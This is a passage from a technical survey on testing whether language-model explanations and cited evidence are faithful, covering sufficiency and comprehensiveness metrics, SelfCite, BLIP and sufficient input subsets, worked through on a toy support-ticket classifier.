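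Shen's 2026 experiment deals with this by comparing the quoted passages with an equal number of random passages of the same length. When the task was to predict whether a trial would be completed, deleting DeepSeek's quoted passages changed its prediction 1.4 times as much as deleting random ones. The ratio for GPT-5.6 Terra was 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the quoted passages affected the prediction no more than random ones. For 37% of trials, DeepSeek returned exactly the same probability without its quoted passages.

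These are poor results for current models, but the models also did badly at the task itself. Their balanced accuracy was 61% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%, so their answers may not have depended strongly on any passage. When they estimated the number of participants, the ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. The weak results on trial completion therefore can't be generalized to all self-selected evidence.

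A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are poorly suited to self-explanations for this reason, and that one run is not definitive. A careful tester would first repeat the full-text run to see whether the label changes even when the text does not. If it does, a different label after the text is shortened is weak evidence against the quotation.

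### Passages that people marked

Elbakian and Carton ran the models on only the evidence that people had marked, not the evidence the models had quoted. They used 300 texts from each of five datasets and compared the models' answers with the correct labels.

On four of the five datasets, both models were more accurate with the marked passages alone than with the full text. On the medical trial articles, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 92.0%, so at least 11 in every 100 answers must have changed. The higher accuracy is useful, but each changed answer counts as a failure in a test of what the model relied on.

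Removing the marked passages lowered accuracy to between 53% and 72%, so the models often answered correctly without them. Among the medical trial articles where GPT-4's own quotations had missed much of the marked evidence, it still answered correctly in 38 of 50 cases without the marked passages. A quotation that differs from the evidence humans marked may be another passage that supports the same answer.

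Elbakian and Carton examined whether a bad quotation can alert a reader to a bad label. On a dataset of personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, the overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the passages people had marked was 0.85 out of 1 when the label was right and 0.15 when it was wrong. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. People had marked passages only in attacks, so when GPT-4 mistook a harmless comment for an attack, anything it quoted counted as wrong. Even so, a reader who sees a harmless sentence quoted as an attack has good reason to reject the label, whether or not that sentence caused GPT-4 to choose it.

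### Self-reported scores against measured ones

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with methods that rerun the model. Their task, entity resolution, is deciding whether two records, such as two listings for a Nikon camera, describe the same thing. The models scored either whole fields, such as the product name, or single words. The experiments covered ten datasets and three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples.

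To test the scores, they removed the top-ranked 10% of the fields or words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better because removing the parts that matter should make performance drop quickly. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while the methods that rerun the model scored below 0.1.

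The models also proposed edits meant to flip their answers. At the level of whole fields, 63–81% of these edits worked, against 82–100% for the rerunning methods. Some of that advantage is built in, because one of the rerunning methods, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer flips, so the edits it returns are already known to work.

Different prompts also produced different explanations for the same pair of records. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the scores from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5, it averaged about 0.6. A different prompt can change how the model reaches its answer as well as how it explains that answer, but a user who sees only one ranking cannot tell how much the prompt's wording affected it.

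Claude's self-explanations scored much worse when the prediction was wrong. With the plain prompt, the faithfulness score differed by 0.47 between right and wrong predictions, and the worked examples reduced the gap to 0.09. The other two models showed almost no gap. This would be a serious weakness, since wrong predictions most need explaining, but their scores are hard to interpret because the score measures performance against the correct answer. If an explanation correctly identifies the word that misled the model, removing that word may restore the correct answer and make the explanation look worse.

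### Ellmer

Teofili and colleagues don't discard self-explanations. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, uses them to decide where to look:

1. The model explains its prediction under each of the three prompts.
2. Ellmer takes the highest-scoring fields or words from each explanation and keeps the ones that appear most often. It starts with half of the fields, or with five words.
3. If the self-reported scores of the chosen parts add up to less than 0.5, Ellmer adds more parts.
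4. A rerunning method such as CERTA then tests only those parts.

The version built on CERTA came within 0.01 of CERTA's faithfulness score on average. It reduced token use by up to a factor of ten according to the paper's abstract, and by a factor of between ten and a hundred according to its results section.

The same idea would suit chips. For a document of 36 sentences, leave-one-out takes 37 runs. If the model first picks five candidates, testing them takes six runs, plus those that produced the quotations. But a sentence the model never mentions may never be tested. Suppose a model marks tickets as urgent because of the customer's six years with the company, but always quotes the failed payout and the deadline. Ellmer would test only the quoted sentences and find that they had little effect. The threshold in step 3 wouldn't help, because it relies on scores the model made up. Deleting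 a few sentences outside the shortlist would make such omissions easier to catch.

### Training a model to pass

Developers can use reruns to improve quotations as well as to measure their quality. Doi and colleagues trained their two models to name the word with the largest measured effect. On tweets, the share of one-word explanations that passed rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger. Training on correct labels alone made almost no difference. Models trained on one style of explanation also improved at others, which suggests they learned more than a format, although all three styles were built around the same influential word.

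SelfCite goes further and uses the rerun itself as the reward. Chuang and colleagues designed it for written answers, in which each statement r cites a set of sentences E from a document C. The reward adds two terms:

probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

reward = drop + hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The first term is high if removing the cited sentences makes the statement less likely. The second is the evidence-only test on a logarithmic scale. The full-text probability cancels out, so the reward compares the cited sentences directly with everything else.

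In the simplest version, the model proposes ten sets of citations for each statement and SelfCite keeps the one with the highest reward. This raised the average citation score on five datasets from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model to prefer the selected citations gave 77.9, and combining training with selection gave 79.1. GPT-4o graded the citations by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statement.

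The reward can fail to penalize citing irrelevant sentences, as the support ticket shows. With "urgent" as the statement and the toy classifier as the model, citing s2 and s3 gives a reward of 0.26, because s4 still supports the answer after they are removed. Adding s4 raises the reward to 1.27. Citing all five sentences, including "Thank you for your help", also gives 1.27.

Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem. They limited the length of citations during selection, and before training they padded the shorter of the two citations being compared with random nearby sentences so that length alone would not distinguish the preferred one. Without the padding, average citation length after training rose from 84 to 153 tokens, and the citation score on one dataset fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Even with the padding, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 produced citations of 195 tokens and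 lost nearly all of the improvement.

Using the test as a reward makes it much less useful for judging the result. When SelfCite only chooses among proposed citations, a pass still shows that the cited text preserves the answer. But SelfCite chose those citations because they scored well, so a high pass rate isn't fair evidence that they are better than citations from a method that never used the test. Training also changes the model, so a higher score afterwards may mean either that the citations are better or that the new model answers more confidently from fragments.

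GPT-4o's grades avoid this circularity, but they measure corroborative evidence. Testing whether the citations became more faithful would require a measure of influence that was not used in training. For example, a tester could delete random sets of sentences and check whether the citations predict which deletions change the answer.

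## Choosing which sentences to show

A language model that quotes its evidence selects a set of sentences itself. Leave-one-out, ContextCite and the other scoring methods only score each sentence, so an interface that uses them needs a rule for choosing which sentences to show as chips. Some rules use only the scores. Others search for a small set of sentences that reproduces the model's answer, which requires running the evidence-only test many times before the user sees anything.

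### Fixed numbers, thresholds and length budgets

The simplest rule shows the k sentences with the highest scores. A threshold rule shows every sentence that scores above a set value. Pirenne, Mokeddem and colleagues tried both in *Exploration of Closed-Domain Question Answering Explainability Methods With a Sentence-Level Rationale Dataset*, varying k from 1 to 5 and the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. They could tune these settings against human-marked sentences, but a developer without such marks has to guess. Tuning against human marks also favors evidence that supports the answer over evidence that influenced it.

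On the support ticket, leave-one-out gives s3 (the Friday deadline) a score of 0.222 and every other sentence zero. With k = 2, the interface also has to show one of the four tied sentences, which could easily be "Thank you for your help." A threshold of 0.1 would show only s3, but on a very confident prediction, where even important sentences score close to zero, it would leave the user with no chips.

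A length budget limits the chips to a share of the text. The fact-checking system in *Read it Twice* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a budget of 5% of the sentences. That allows five chips for a 100-sentence document but less than one for the five-sentence support ticket, so a budget also needs a minimum.

All of these rules choose sentences without a check that together they are enough to produce the answer. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) showed that the chosen text is often not enough. They trained a network to predict ratings from beer reviews, then kept only the top-scoring words from LIME and other methods, using as many words as their own method needed. The network's output on those words often fell well below the threshold for a positive rating.

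### Sets that keep the answer

A search avoids this problem by testing sets of sentences instead of scoring each sentence separately. A set is sufficient if the model gives the same answer from it alone. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its sentences changes the answer.

The support ticket's five sentences have only 32 subsets, counting the empty one, so we can list them all. The 28 subsets that contain s2, s3 or s4 each have a z of at least 1 and keep the label "urgent". Only three of those are minimal: {s2}, {s3} and {s4}. Each gives a probability of 0.731.

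A support manager who saw only s2 would conclude that a payout failed this morning. Someone who saw only s3 would know about a deadline but not that anything had gone wrong, and s4 describes an error on Tuesday that might be fixed by now. The classifier gave the full ticket 0.953 because it counted both a payout problem and a deadline, and no single chip shows both.

With a stricter threshold that requires the evidence to keep the probability at 0.9 or above, the minimal sets are {s2, s3} and {s3, s4}, and either would be a better explanation. The explanation therefore depends on the threshold, which users rarely see.

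### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues' method finds what they call sufficient input subsets. They applied it to words, pixels and DNA bases, replacing whatever they removed with an average value. For sentences, with plain deletion, it works like this:

1. Choose a threshold τ that the model's output must reach, such as a probability of 0.5 for the predicted class.
2. Start with the full text and run the model without each remaining sentence in turn. Remove the sentence whose absence leaves the output highest, and put it on top of a stack. Repeat until no sentences remain.
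3. Take sentences back off the stack, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches τ. These sentences are the first sufficient input subset.
4. Delete that subset from the original text and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest. Stop when the rest no longer reaches τ.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the algorithm breaks ties by removing the earlier sentence. On the support ticket, it removes s1, s2, s5, s3 and s4, in that order. It then adds s4 back. Since s4 alone gives a probability of 0.731, the first subset is {s4}. The next two rounds return {s3} and {s2}. The search then stops because the remaining sentences, s1 and s5, together give a probability of only 0.269, which is below τ.

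With τ at 0.9, the same procedure returns only {s3, s4}. It can't also return {s2, s3}, because its subsets never overlap and it has already used s3. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same limitation with a text for which "Tastes" plus "good" and "Tastes" plus "refreshing" are each sufficient, but the method finds only one of the two pairs.

Every subset the method returns is minimal. At each step, it removes the sentence whose removal lowers the output least, so if that takes the output below τ, removing any other sentence would too.

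Carter and colleagues remove everything before building the set back up because the output can fall below τ and later recover. In one image of a handwritten 9, stopping at the first drop would have left an unnecessarily large set of pixels. A much smaller set, found later in the removal, still gave the correct digit a probability of 0.704.

The method returns nothing if the model would make the same decision on an empty input. The toy classifier predicts "not urgent" for a blank ticket, so any ticket it classifies as "not urgent" gets no chips. Carter and colleagues defend this by arguing that it is hard to say which part of an input is responsible for a default decision.

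The main drawback is that finding the first subset takes n(n + 1)/2 runs for n sentences, or 666 for a document of 36 sentences. The runs within each round of removals are independent, so a developer can send them together.

### BLIP

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) present BLIP, a cheaper way to search long documents. They work with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force records, a collection of more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. The journalists have to check each name a language model returns, which often means reading dozens of pages.

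BLIP looks for a "verifiable provenance", which is the evidence-only test used as a definition. Let L(T, Q) be the answer that model L gives to question Q about text T. A selection P of sentences from T, kept in their original order, is a verifiable provenance if

L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q).

For a classifier, "equivalent" can mean having the same label. For written answers, another language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and such judges were correct on about 94% of 2,000 test pairs. Lin and colleagues use "minimal" in the same sense as above.

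The search has two phases. In the pruning phase, BLIP splits the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. The ranking comes either from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or from a language model that scores each block from 1 to 10. BLIP can then look for enough blocks in two ways:

- **Bottom-up:** It adds blocks in order of rank until the model gives the original answer. This is cheap if the top few blocks are enough. Three blocks mean reading 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 blocks in total, but 15 blocks mean reading 120.
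- **Top-down:** It runs a binary search for the shortest part of the ranking that works, testing the top half and then moving up or down. This reads roughly 19 to 67 blocks.

An adaptive version starts bottom-up and switches to the binary search after about eight blocks.

In the refinement phase, BLIP goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one it can remove without changing the answer. If more than about ten sentences remain, it tries deleting one, then two, then four at a time, going back to one whenever the answer changes. The two rankings, two directions and two ways of refining combine into eight strategies, and the adaptive strategy is a ninth.

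BLIP repeats the refinement until a whole pass removes nothing, which means that deleting any one of the remaining sentences changed the answer. The result is therefore minimal for any question and any model, as long as the model answers consistently. When Lin and colleagues repeated questions 50 times with randomness turned off, 97% to 99.8% of the answers were equivalent, depending on the model and dataset.

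BLIP was tested with GPT-4o-mini on seven datasets. The table shows the five with ordinary text, each with 500 questions. For comparison, the last column shows how often GPT-4o gave the same answer from sentences it had picked itself.

| Dataset | Share of text BLIP kept | Cost of BLIP relative to the original question | GPT-4o's own picks reproduced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 3.3% | 1.3 times | 65% |
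| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 4.6% | 1.1 times | 77% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 7.9% | 1.1 times | 79% |
| CUAD (contracts) | 2.8% | 1.4 times | 71% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 11.3% | 1.2 times | 76% |

BLIP's own selections reproduced the answer every time. Making them takes little compute compared with deleting sentences one at a time from a full Qasper paper, which takes over 100 times as much as answering the original question.

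The other two datasets each contain 100 questions about large tables and list the rows needed for each answer. BLIP's selection always included those rows and matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of the questions. GPT-4o's own picks matched exactly for 62% to 79%.

### When dropping one sentence at a time misses a smaller set

Deleting sentences one at a time works well if adding text never undoes an answer. This holds for the toy classifier because no sentence lowers z. In real messages, however, added text can undo an answer, as in this ticket: "My payout failed. It has now arrived. Sorry, that was a different payout."

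A sensible classifier would return "urgent" for the whole ticket and for "My payout failed" alone. It might well return "not urgent" for any two of the three sentences. Without the apology, the problem seems to be over, and without the middle sentence, the apology seems to take back the complaint. Every single deletion would then change the answer, so BLIP would keep all three sentences, although "My payout failed" is enough.

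Lin and colleagues give an abstract version of this case. Both sets are minimal in their sense, but only the single sentence is "strictly minimal", meaning that no smaller selection from it gives the same answer. Carter and colleagues' method can find the single sentence because it keeps removing text after the answer has changed, but it might miss it by removing "My payout failed" too early.

How often this matters depends on whether a sufficient set stays sufficient when other sentences are added. Lin and colleagues call a task strongly monotonic if it always does. For each question, they took a minimal set and sampled 100 larger sets that contained it. On average, 88% to 94% of the larger sets produced the original answer, depending on the model. The failure rate of roughly one in ten is high, given that a simple search assumes there are no failures.

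They also define a weaker property, which requires only that some chain of sufficient sets leads from the small set to the full text, adding one sentence at a time. They found such a chain for about 97% to 99% of questions. They state that a minimal set is then also strictly minimal, which the strong property guarantees but the weaker one does not. For example, the chain from {s1} to a four-sentence text might add s4 first, while {s1, s2, s3} is minimal even though it contains the sufficient set {s1}.

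Another response is to reject small sets that other text can overturn. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) does this for documents that a language model retrieves before answering. A set counts only if every larger set containing it leads to the same outcome. "My payout failed" would not qualify, because adding "It has now arrived" changes the answer. This kind of explanation is more demanding and arguably better, since it describes how the model behaves with the rest of the text present as well as absent. RUBEN starts with all the documents and tries progressively smaller sets. Once a set fails, it can skip that set's subsets, but a document with many sentences can still have too many sets to check.

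### The cost of finding the smallest set

In general, the only way to be certain of finding the smallest sufficient set of sentences is to try the subsets, and a text with n sentences has 2^n of them. Starting with the smallest subsets makes an exhaustive search feasible when a few sentences are sufficient. A 36-sentence document has roughly 69 billion subsets, but only 7,806 of them contain one to three sentences.

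Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for a common type of neural network when a fixed value replaces whatever is removed. This means no algorithm can always find that set in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

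Bassan and colleagues proved that even finding a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard, for any ε above zero. Returning the entire input is already within a factor of n, so no efficient method can guarantee a much better result in the worst case.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reaches a similar result for an easier goal, which is to find a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, even if it isn't the smallest overall. A set counts as sufficient if it meets a chosen level when values from a dataset fill in the rest. No polynomial-time algorithm can find such a set for neural networks unless P = NP.

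BLIP doesn't contradict these results because it guarantees only that no single sentence can be removed. Checking this by deleting one sentence at a time takes at most n(n + 1)/2 runs, since every pass except the last removes a sentence. The complexity results also describe the worst case over all networks and, as Bassan and colleagues note, don't directly limit how fast a heuristic runs in practice. For a short ticket, the larger problem is usually that several small sets exist and the interface has to choose one.

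### Which of several sets the user sees

On the support ticket, BLIP deletes sentences from last to first. It drops s5, s4 and s3, keeps s2 because it is needed, and then drops s1. The user sees "My payout failed this morning." Deleting from first to last would leave s4 instead, and the chip would be about Tuesday's error.

Lin and colleagues chose the last-to-first order to save money, because consecutive runs then begin with the same text, which many providers charge less to process again. The choice is sensible engineering, but it means a pricing rule can determine which explanation the user gets. On longer documents, the relevance ranking also affects the result.

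BLIP can also return several minimal sets by repeatedly splitting the text in half and following the parts that still reproduce the answer. Asking for up to five sets instead of one raised the computation from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. BLIP may not find every minimal set in the text.

Minimal sets and Shapley values can disagree even when both are correct. On the support ticket, the Shapley values for z give the deadline twice the credit of either payout sentence, while the three minimal sets treat all three sentences alike. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation of this kind. Shapley values describe how the model behaves across many shortened versions of the input, while a minimal set describes one version that is enough for the prediction. Users can't tell which kind of explanation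 they are seeing unless the interface labels the chips.

### Choosing evidence with the test it must pass

Chips selected with BLIP will pass the evidence-only test, because BLIP rejects every selection that fails it. As with SelfCite, passing is therefore not independent evidence of faithfulness. Running the test again can only reveal an inconsistent model or a bug.

The same applies to published comparisons. Lin and colleagues report that BLIP reproduces the answer over 30% more often than the best alternative. That is a good reason to use BLIP for extracts that need to reproduce the answer, but the result follows from how BLIP works and doesn't show which method better identifies what the model used. Carter and colleagues' beer-review comparison has the same bias, because their method builds word sets to reach the threshold and the other methods do not. Hu and colleagues build the test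 into training by giving their evidence picker a better score if the selected sentences alone lead to the correct verdict.

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) propose that if a score measures the quality of an explanation, we can search for the explanation with the best score. They combined sufficiency with comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls when the evidence is removed. Their search ranks the words one at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences it scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the usual methods, and 0.006 for a random order.

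Zhou and Shah tested whether a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it, and found little cause for concern. Their explanations also did well on average on other measures, and were competitive in tests where the correct explanation was known. The tests with known answers are more convincing, because several of the other measures also rely on deleting words and so are not fully independent. Selecting explanations with a test therefore needn't produce bad ones, but showing that they are good requires a different test.

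Carter and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They trained networks on 422 datasets to predict where proteins bind to DNA, then compared the DNA bases their method selected with known binding patterns. Their method's selections were closer to these patterns than those of the other methods. The comparison assumes that an accurate network must have learned the real pattern, which is plausible but not certain. They also found that a set of bases selected for one network was usually insufficient for another network trained on the same task, so the sets depend on the model.

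For chips, a developer could delete the selected sentences from the full text. On the support ticket, {s2} passes the evidence-only test but has a leave-one-out score of zero, so the developer would learn something from the deletion that they did not learn from the search.

It is also possible to search for evidence for an answer the model didn't give. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince QA Models* describes a system that assigns a separate search agent to each possible answer. Each agent looks for the sentences that make its own answer most probable to a judge model. On the support ticket, an agent for "urgent" could show s2 alone and get a probability of 0.731. An agent for "not urgent" could show s1 alone and get exactly the same probability for its answer. (A selection can also give the answer away through what it leaves out.)

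### Reproducing an answer without explaining it

BLIP guarantees that the model gives an equivalent answer from the selected sentences alone, and that removing any one of them would break this equivalence. The guarantee covers only the model's behavior on the shortened text, so it doesn't establish that the model relied on those sentences when it read the full text.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks when a scientific paper was published. One minimal set is a line in the reference list that gives the same year for a different paper. The model returns the right year from that line, so the line passes, but it doesn't support the answer. They conclude that only a person can tell such sets from useful ones.

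Averages cause a similar problem. If a text lists the numbers 1 to 5 and the question asks for their average, the number 3 alone gives the same answer, even though the average depends on all five numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that minimal sets are less useful for questions that involve averages or negation.

The same gap appears in ordinary classification. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* describes a text in which the word "amazing" occurs twice. Either occurrence alone is enough for the model's prediction, but the model did not rely on the second one to make its decision. A search that found the second "amazing" would return a set that passes the test but misidentifies the cause.

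People may still find such extracts helpful. In a study by Lin and colleagues, eight participants rated how useful the selected text was for judging an answer. BLIP's extracts averaged 4.75 out of 5, while passages chosen by text similarity averaged 3.1. These ratings concern how well the extracts support an answer. A chip selected this way could accurately be labelled "the model gives the same answer from this text alone", but the label "the model based its answer on this" would need further evidence.

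## Running the model again on the evidence alone

BLIP runs the evidence-only test while it chooses the sentences. With most other methods, a tester runs the test afterwards and has to decide how to remove the rest of the text, which outputs to compare and what result counts as good. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that such choices are part of what the tester is claiming about the model.

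### What changes between the two runs

Let p(a | T) be the probability that the model gives to answer a after reading text T. On the full document D, the most probable answer is â, with probability p(â | D). The tester then runs the model on the evidence sentences E alone, in their original order, and records p(â | E), even if the model now prefers another answer. (Researchers also call this sequence "predict-select-verify".)

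The decision models that Cheng and colleagues tested receive the document, question and options in separate fields, so a rerun needs to change only the document field. Changing the other fields can have large effects. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, found that adding a one-line description to each option raised Jev's accuracy by 10.7 to 25.0 points when the option names were vague or invented.

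Jev 1.13 sometimes answers the same request differently. When Bodner resent identical requests, the top option stayed the same for 96.8% to 100% of them. At 96.8%, about 3 in 100 sets of chips would fail the test even if the tester had removed nothing.

### Four ways to remove the rest of the text

The simplest method, which works on any model, is to delete all the text except the evidence. Deletion makes the text much shorter and puts sentences that were far apart next to each other.

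A tester can also replace each removed word with a placeholder, which keeps the length of the text and the positions of the remaining words. This works best if the placeholder appeared in the model's training. BERT and ModernBERT were trained partly to fill in masked words, so they have a suitable mask token. Pythia and GPT-Neo do not, so Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used a random embedding instead. Deletion and masking produced similar sufficiency scores on all four models. This suggests that the choice matters little for small classifiers, but the models had at most 160 million parameters, and the result may not hold for the many decision models that have billions.

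Placeholders can also push predictions towards one category. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They measure this bias over many inputs:

missingness bias = Σ_c q(c) · log(q(c) / p(c))

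Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model puts in category c, and q(c) is the share after random parts of each input are removed. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. If a classifier labelled 50% of complete tickets urgent but only 20% of tickets with missing words, the bias would be 0.19 (with natural logarithms). Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. This matters for chips because an evidence-only run often removes more than 90% of a long document.

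Attention masking leaves the words in the input but stops the model from attending to them. It requires access to the model's internals and doesn't work on every model. AT2 originally used it, but when Cheng and colleagues adapted AT2 to Qwen models, they had to delete the words instead. Some layers in those models use linear attention, which has no attention weights to block, so the masked words would still have influenced the answer.

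The remaining option is to replace the unselected text with neutral filler, such as notices about room bookings in a support ticket. The text keeps its length and is still made of ordinary sentences. But the model may not treat the filler as neutral, and experiments on Laya, described below, show how much damage it can do.

Sridhar and colleagues list more elaborate replacements, such as averaging the output over many plausible substitute words or asking a second model to write realistic text for the gaps, and warn that these can introduce distortions of their own. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses "soft" versions of the test, which disturb each word according to its importance score instead of keeping or removing it. These versions suit methods that score every word, but they fit evidence chips less well because an interface either shows a sentence as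 a chip or doesn't.

### Comparing the results

The simplest comparison is whether the label stayed the same, which is easy to explain to users but hides any loss of confidence.

The standard measures of the change in probability come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence:

sufficiency = p(â | D) − p(â | E)

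comprehensiveness = p(â | D) − p(â | D without E)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when it is run on the evidence alone, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the evidence is removed and the rest of the input is kept, so higher is better.

On the support ticket, keeping only s3 (the Friday deadline) gives a sufficiency of 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222, and the label stays the same. For a single sentence, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out score, so for s3 it is also 0.222.

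Shanklin and colleagues proved that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that choosing between these measures is not a neutral decision. Suppose a classifier marks a ticket as urgent only if it mentions both a failed payment and a deadline, and one ticket states each of them twice. If the chips are one sentence about the failure and one about the deadline, they are enough to keep the answer, but removing them doesn't change it because the ticket still states both facts. If the chips are instead the two sentences about the failure, they aren't enough on their own, but removing them changes the answer. The mixed pair therefore does better on sufficiency, while the two failure sentences do better on comprehensiveness.

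Sufficiency can also be negative, which means the model was more confident with the evidence alone than with the full text. Muscato and colleagues report averages as low as −0.036 for some hate-speech classifiers. In an example from Kamp and colleagues, the model assigned a higher probability of positive sentiment to the words "the greatest family-oriented" than to the full film review they came from.

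Kamp and colleagues therefore suggest reading the score as the "contextual impact" of the removed text. A score near zero means removing the text made little difference to the probability. It doesn't show that the remaining text was informative, because a model that gives every input the same probability also scores zero.

Versions of BERT and GPT-Neo were right much more often on the 10% of texts with the highest scores than on the 10% with the lowest. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result may be partly arithmetic, because their score uses the probability of the correct label, which can only fall a long way if it starts high.

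When there are more than two options, a tester can compare the whole distribution. Suppose a model gives a ticket probabilities of 0.60 for billing, 0.35 for technical support and 0.05 for sales, and running it on the evidence alone gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The label is the same and sufficiency is zero, but the second choice has changed from technical support to sales, which matters if the company uses the second choice as a fallback. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.30.

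Finally, the result depends on how much text counts as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes use one length for a whole dataset, set to the average length of the evidence people marked. To test a ranking rather than a single selection, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the scores:

average sufficiency = (1/n) · Σ_k [p(â | D) − p(â | E_k)]

where E_k is the evidence at the kth length and n is the number of lengths.

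For a five-sentence ticket, testing the top one, two and three sentences makes more sense than using percentages. If a method ranks the sentences s3, s2, s4, the three scores are 0.222, 0 and 0, which average 0.074. If it ranks them s3, s1, s2, the average is 0.148. Testing only the top sentence would give both rankings the same score. The average describes the whole ranking, but a user who sees two chips needs the score for those two.

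### The empty document as a baseline

Using any of these scores assumes that the answer came from the document. A tester can check this by blanking the document and seeing what the model predicts. A decision model's prompt still contains the question and the options, so this test shows how strongly those and the model's general tendencies favor the answer without the document.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, build this check into the score. They first measure the "null difference", which is how much confidence the model loses without any document:

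null difference = max(0, p(â | D) − p(â | blank))

They reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and rescale it so that a blank document scores 0 and a full document scores 1. Their formula simplifies to:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(â | D) − p(â | E)) / null difference

They limit the result to between 0 and 1. It can be read as the share of the document's effect on confidence that the evidence alone reproduces. Normalised comprehensiveness is comprehensiveness, set to zero if negative, divided by the null difference.

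On the support ticket, a blank document gives P(urgent) = 0.269, so the null difference is 0.684. Keeping only s3 gives a normalised sufficiency of 1 − 0.222/0.684 = 0.676, so the deadline alone reproduces about two thirds of the full ticket's effect on P(urgent).

Now suppose we change the constant in the toy classifier from −1 to +1:

z = +1, plus 2 if s2 or s4 is present, plus 2 if s3 is present.

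A blank ticket now has z = 1, so the classifier labels it urgent with a probability of 0.731. A ticket containing only s1, "I have been a customer for six years," gets the same result. If an interface showed s1 as its only chip, the label would stay the same and the chip would pass the evidence-only test, although s1 has no effect on the classifier. The table compares the two versions.

| Text shown | P(urgent), constant −1 | Sufficiency | Normalised sufficiency | P(urgent), constant +1 | Sufficiency | Normalised sufficiency |
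|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ticket | 0.953 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 and s3 | 0.953 | 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0 | 1 |
| s3 only | 0.731 | 0.222 | 0.676 | 0.953 | 0.041 | 0.845 |
| s1 only | 0.269 | 0.684 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.262 | 0 |
| Blank | 0.269 | 0.684 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.262 | 0 |

Comparing probabilities instead of labels only partly solves the problem. With the new constant, the irrelevant s1 has a sufficiency of 0.262, not much worse than the deadline's 0.222 under the original rule. Normalised sufficiency separates them clearly, with 0 for s1 and 0.676 for the deadline.

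Carton and colleagues found the same problem in real data. In one dataset, people had marked the personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia edits, so comments without an attack usually had little or nothing marked. The fine-tuned language model they tested, RoBERTa, predicted "no attack" for an empty input, so an empty explanation appeared almost perfectly sufficient. For the comment "makes sense. have a good one", for example, the unnormalised score was 0.971 out of 1. After normalisation, the evidence for "no attack" was barely more informative than an empty input.

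Normalisation also makes comparisons between categories fairer. In a fact-checking dataset, removing the marked evidence seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but this difference largely disappeared after normalisation. Similar gaps remained for film reviews and reading comprehension, so the model's default answer can't explain every gap.

Comparing models is risky too. On five of the six datasets, human-marked evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are simpler and usually less accurate. A developer who replaced an old classifier with a better one might therefore see the chips' scores get worse.

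The normalised score stops working when the answer is the model's default, which is also when the search for sufficient input subsets finds nothing. If a ticket contains only s1 and s5, the original toy classifier gives the same output as for a blank ticket, so the null difference is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A very small null difference makes the score unstable. If the full text gives 0.74 and a blank gives 0.73, a change of half a percentage point in the evidence-only run moves the score by 0.5.

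### What Laya does when the evidence is missing

A tester might hope to recognise such cases from the model's confidence, because a model with nothing relevant to read ought to be less sure of its answer. Khan and T (2026) tested this on Laya in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*

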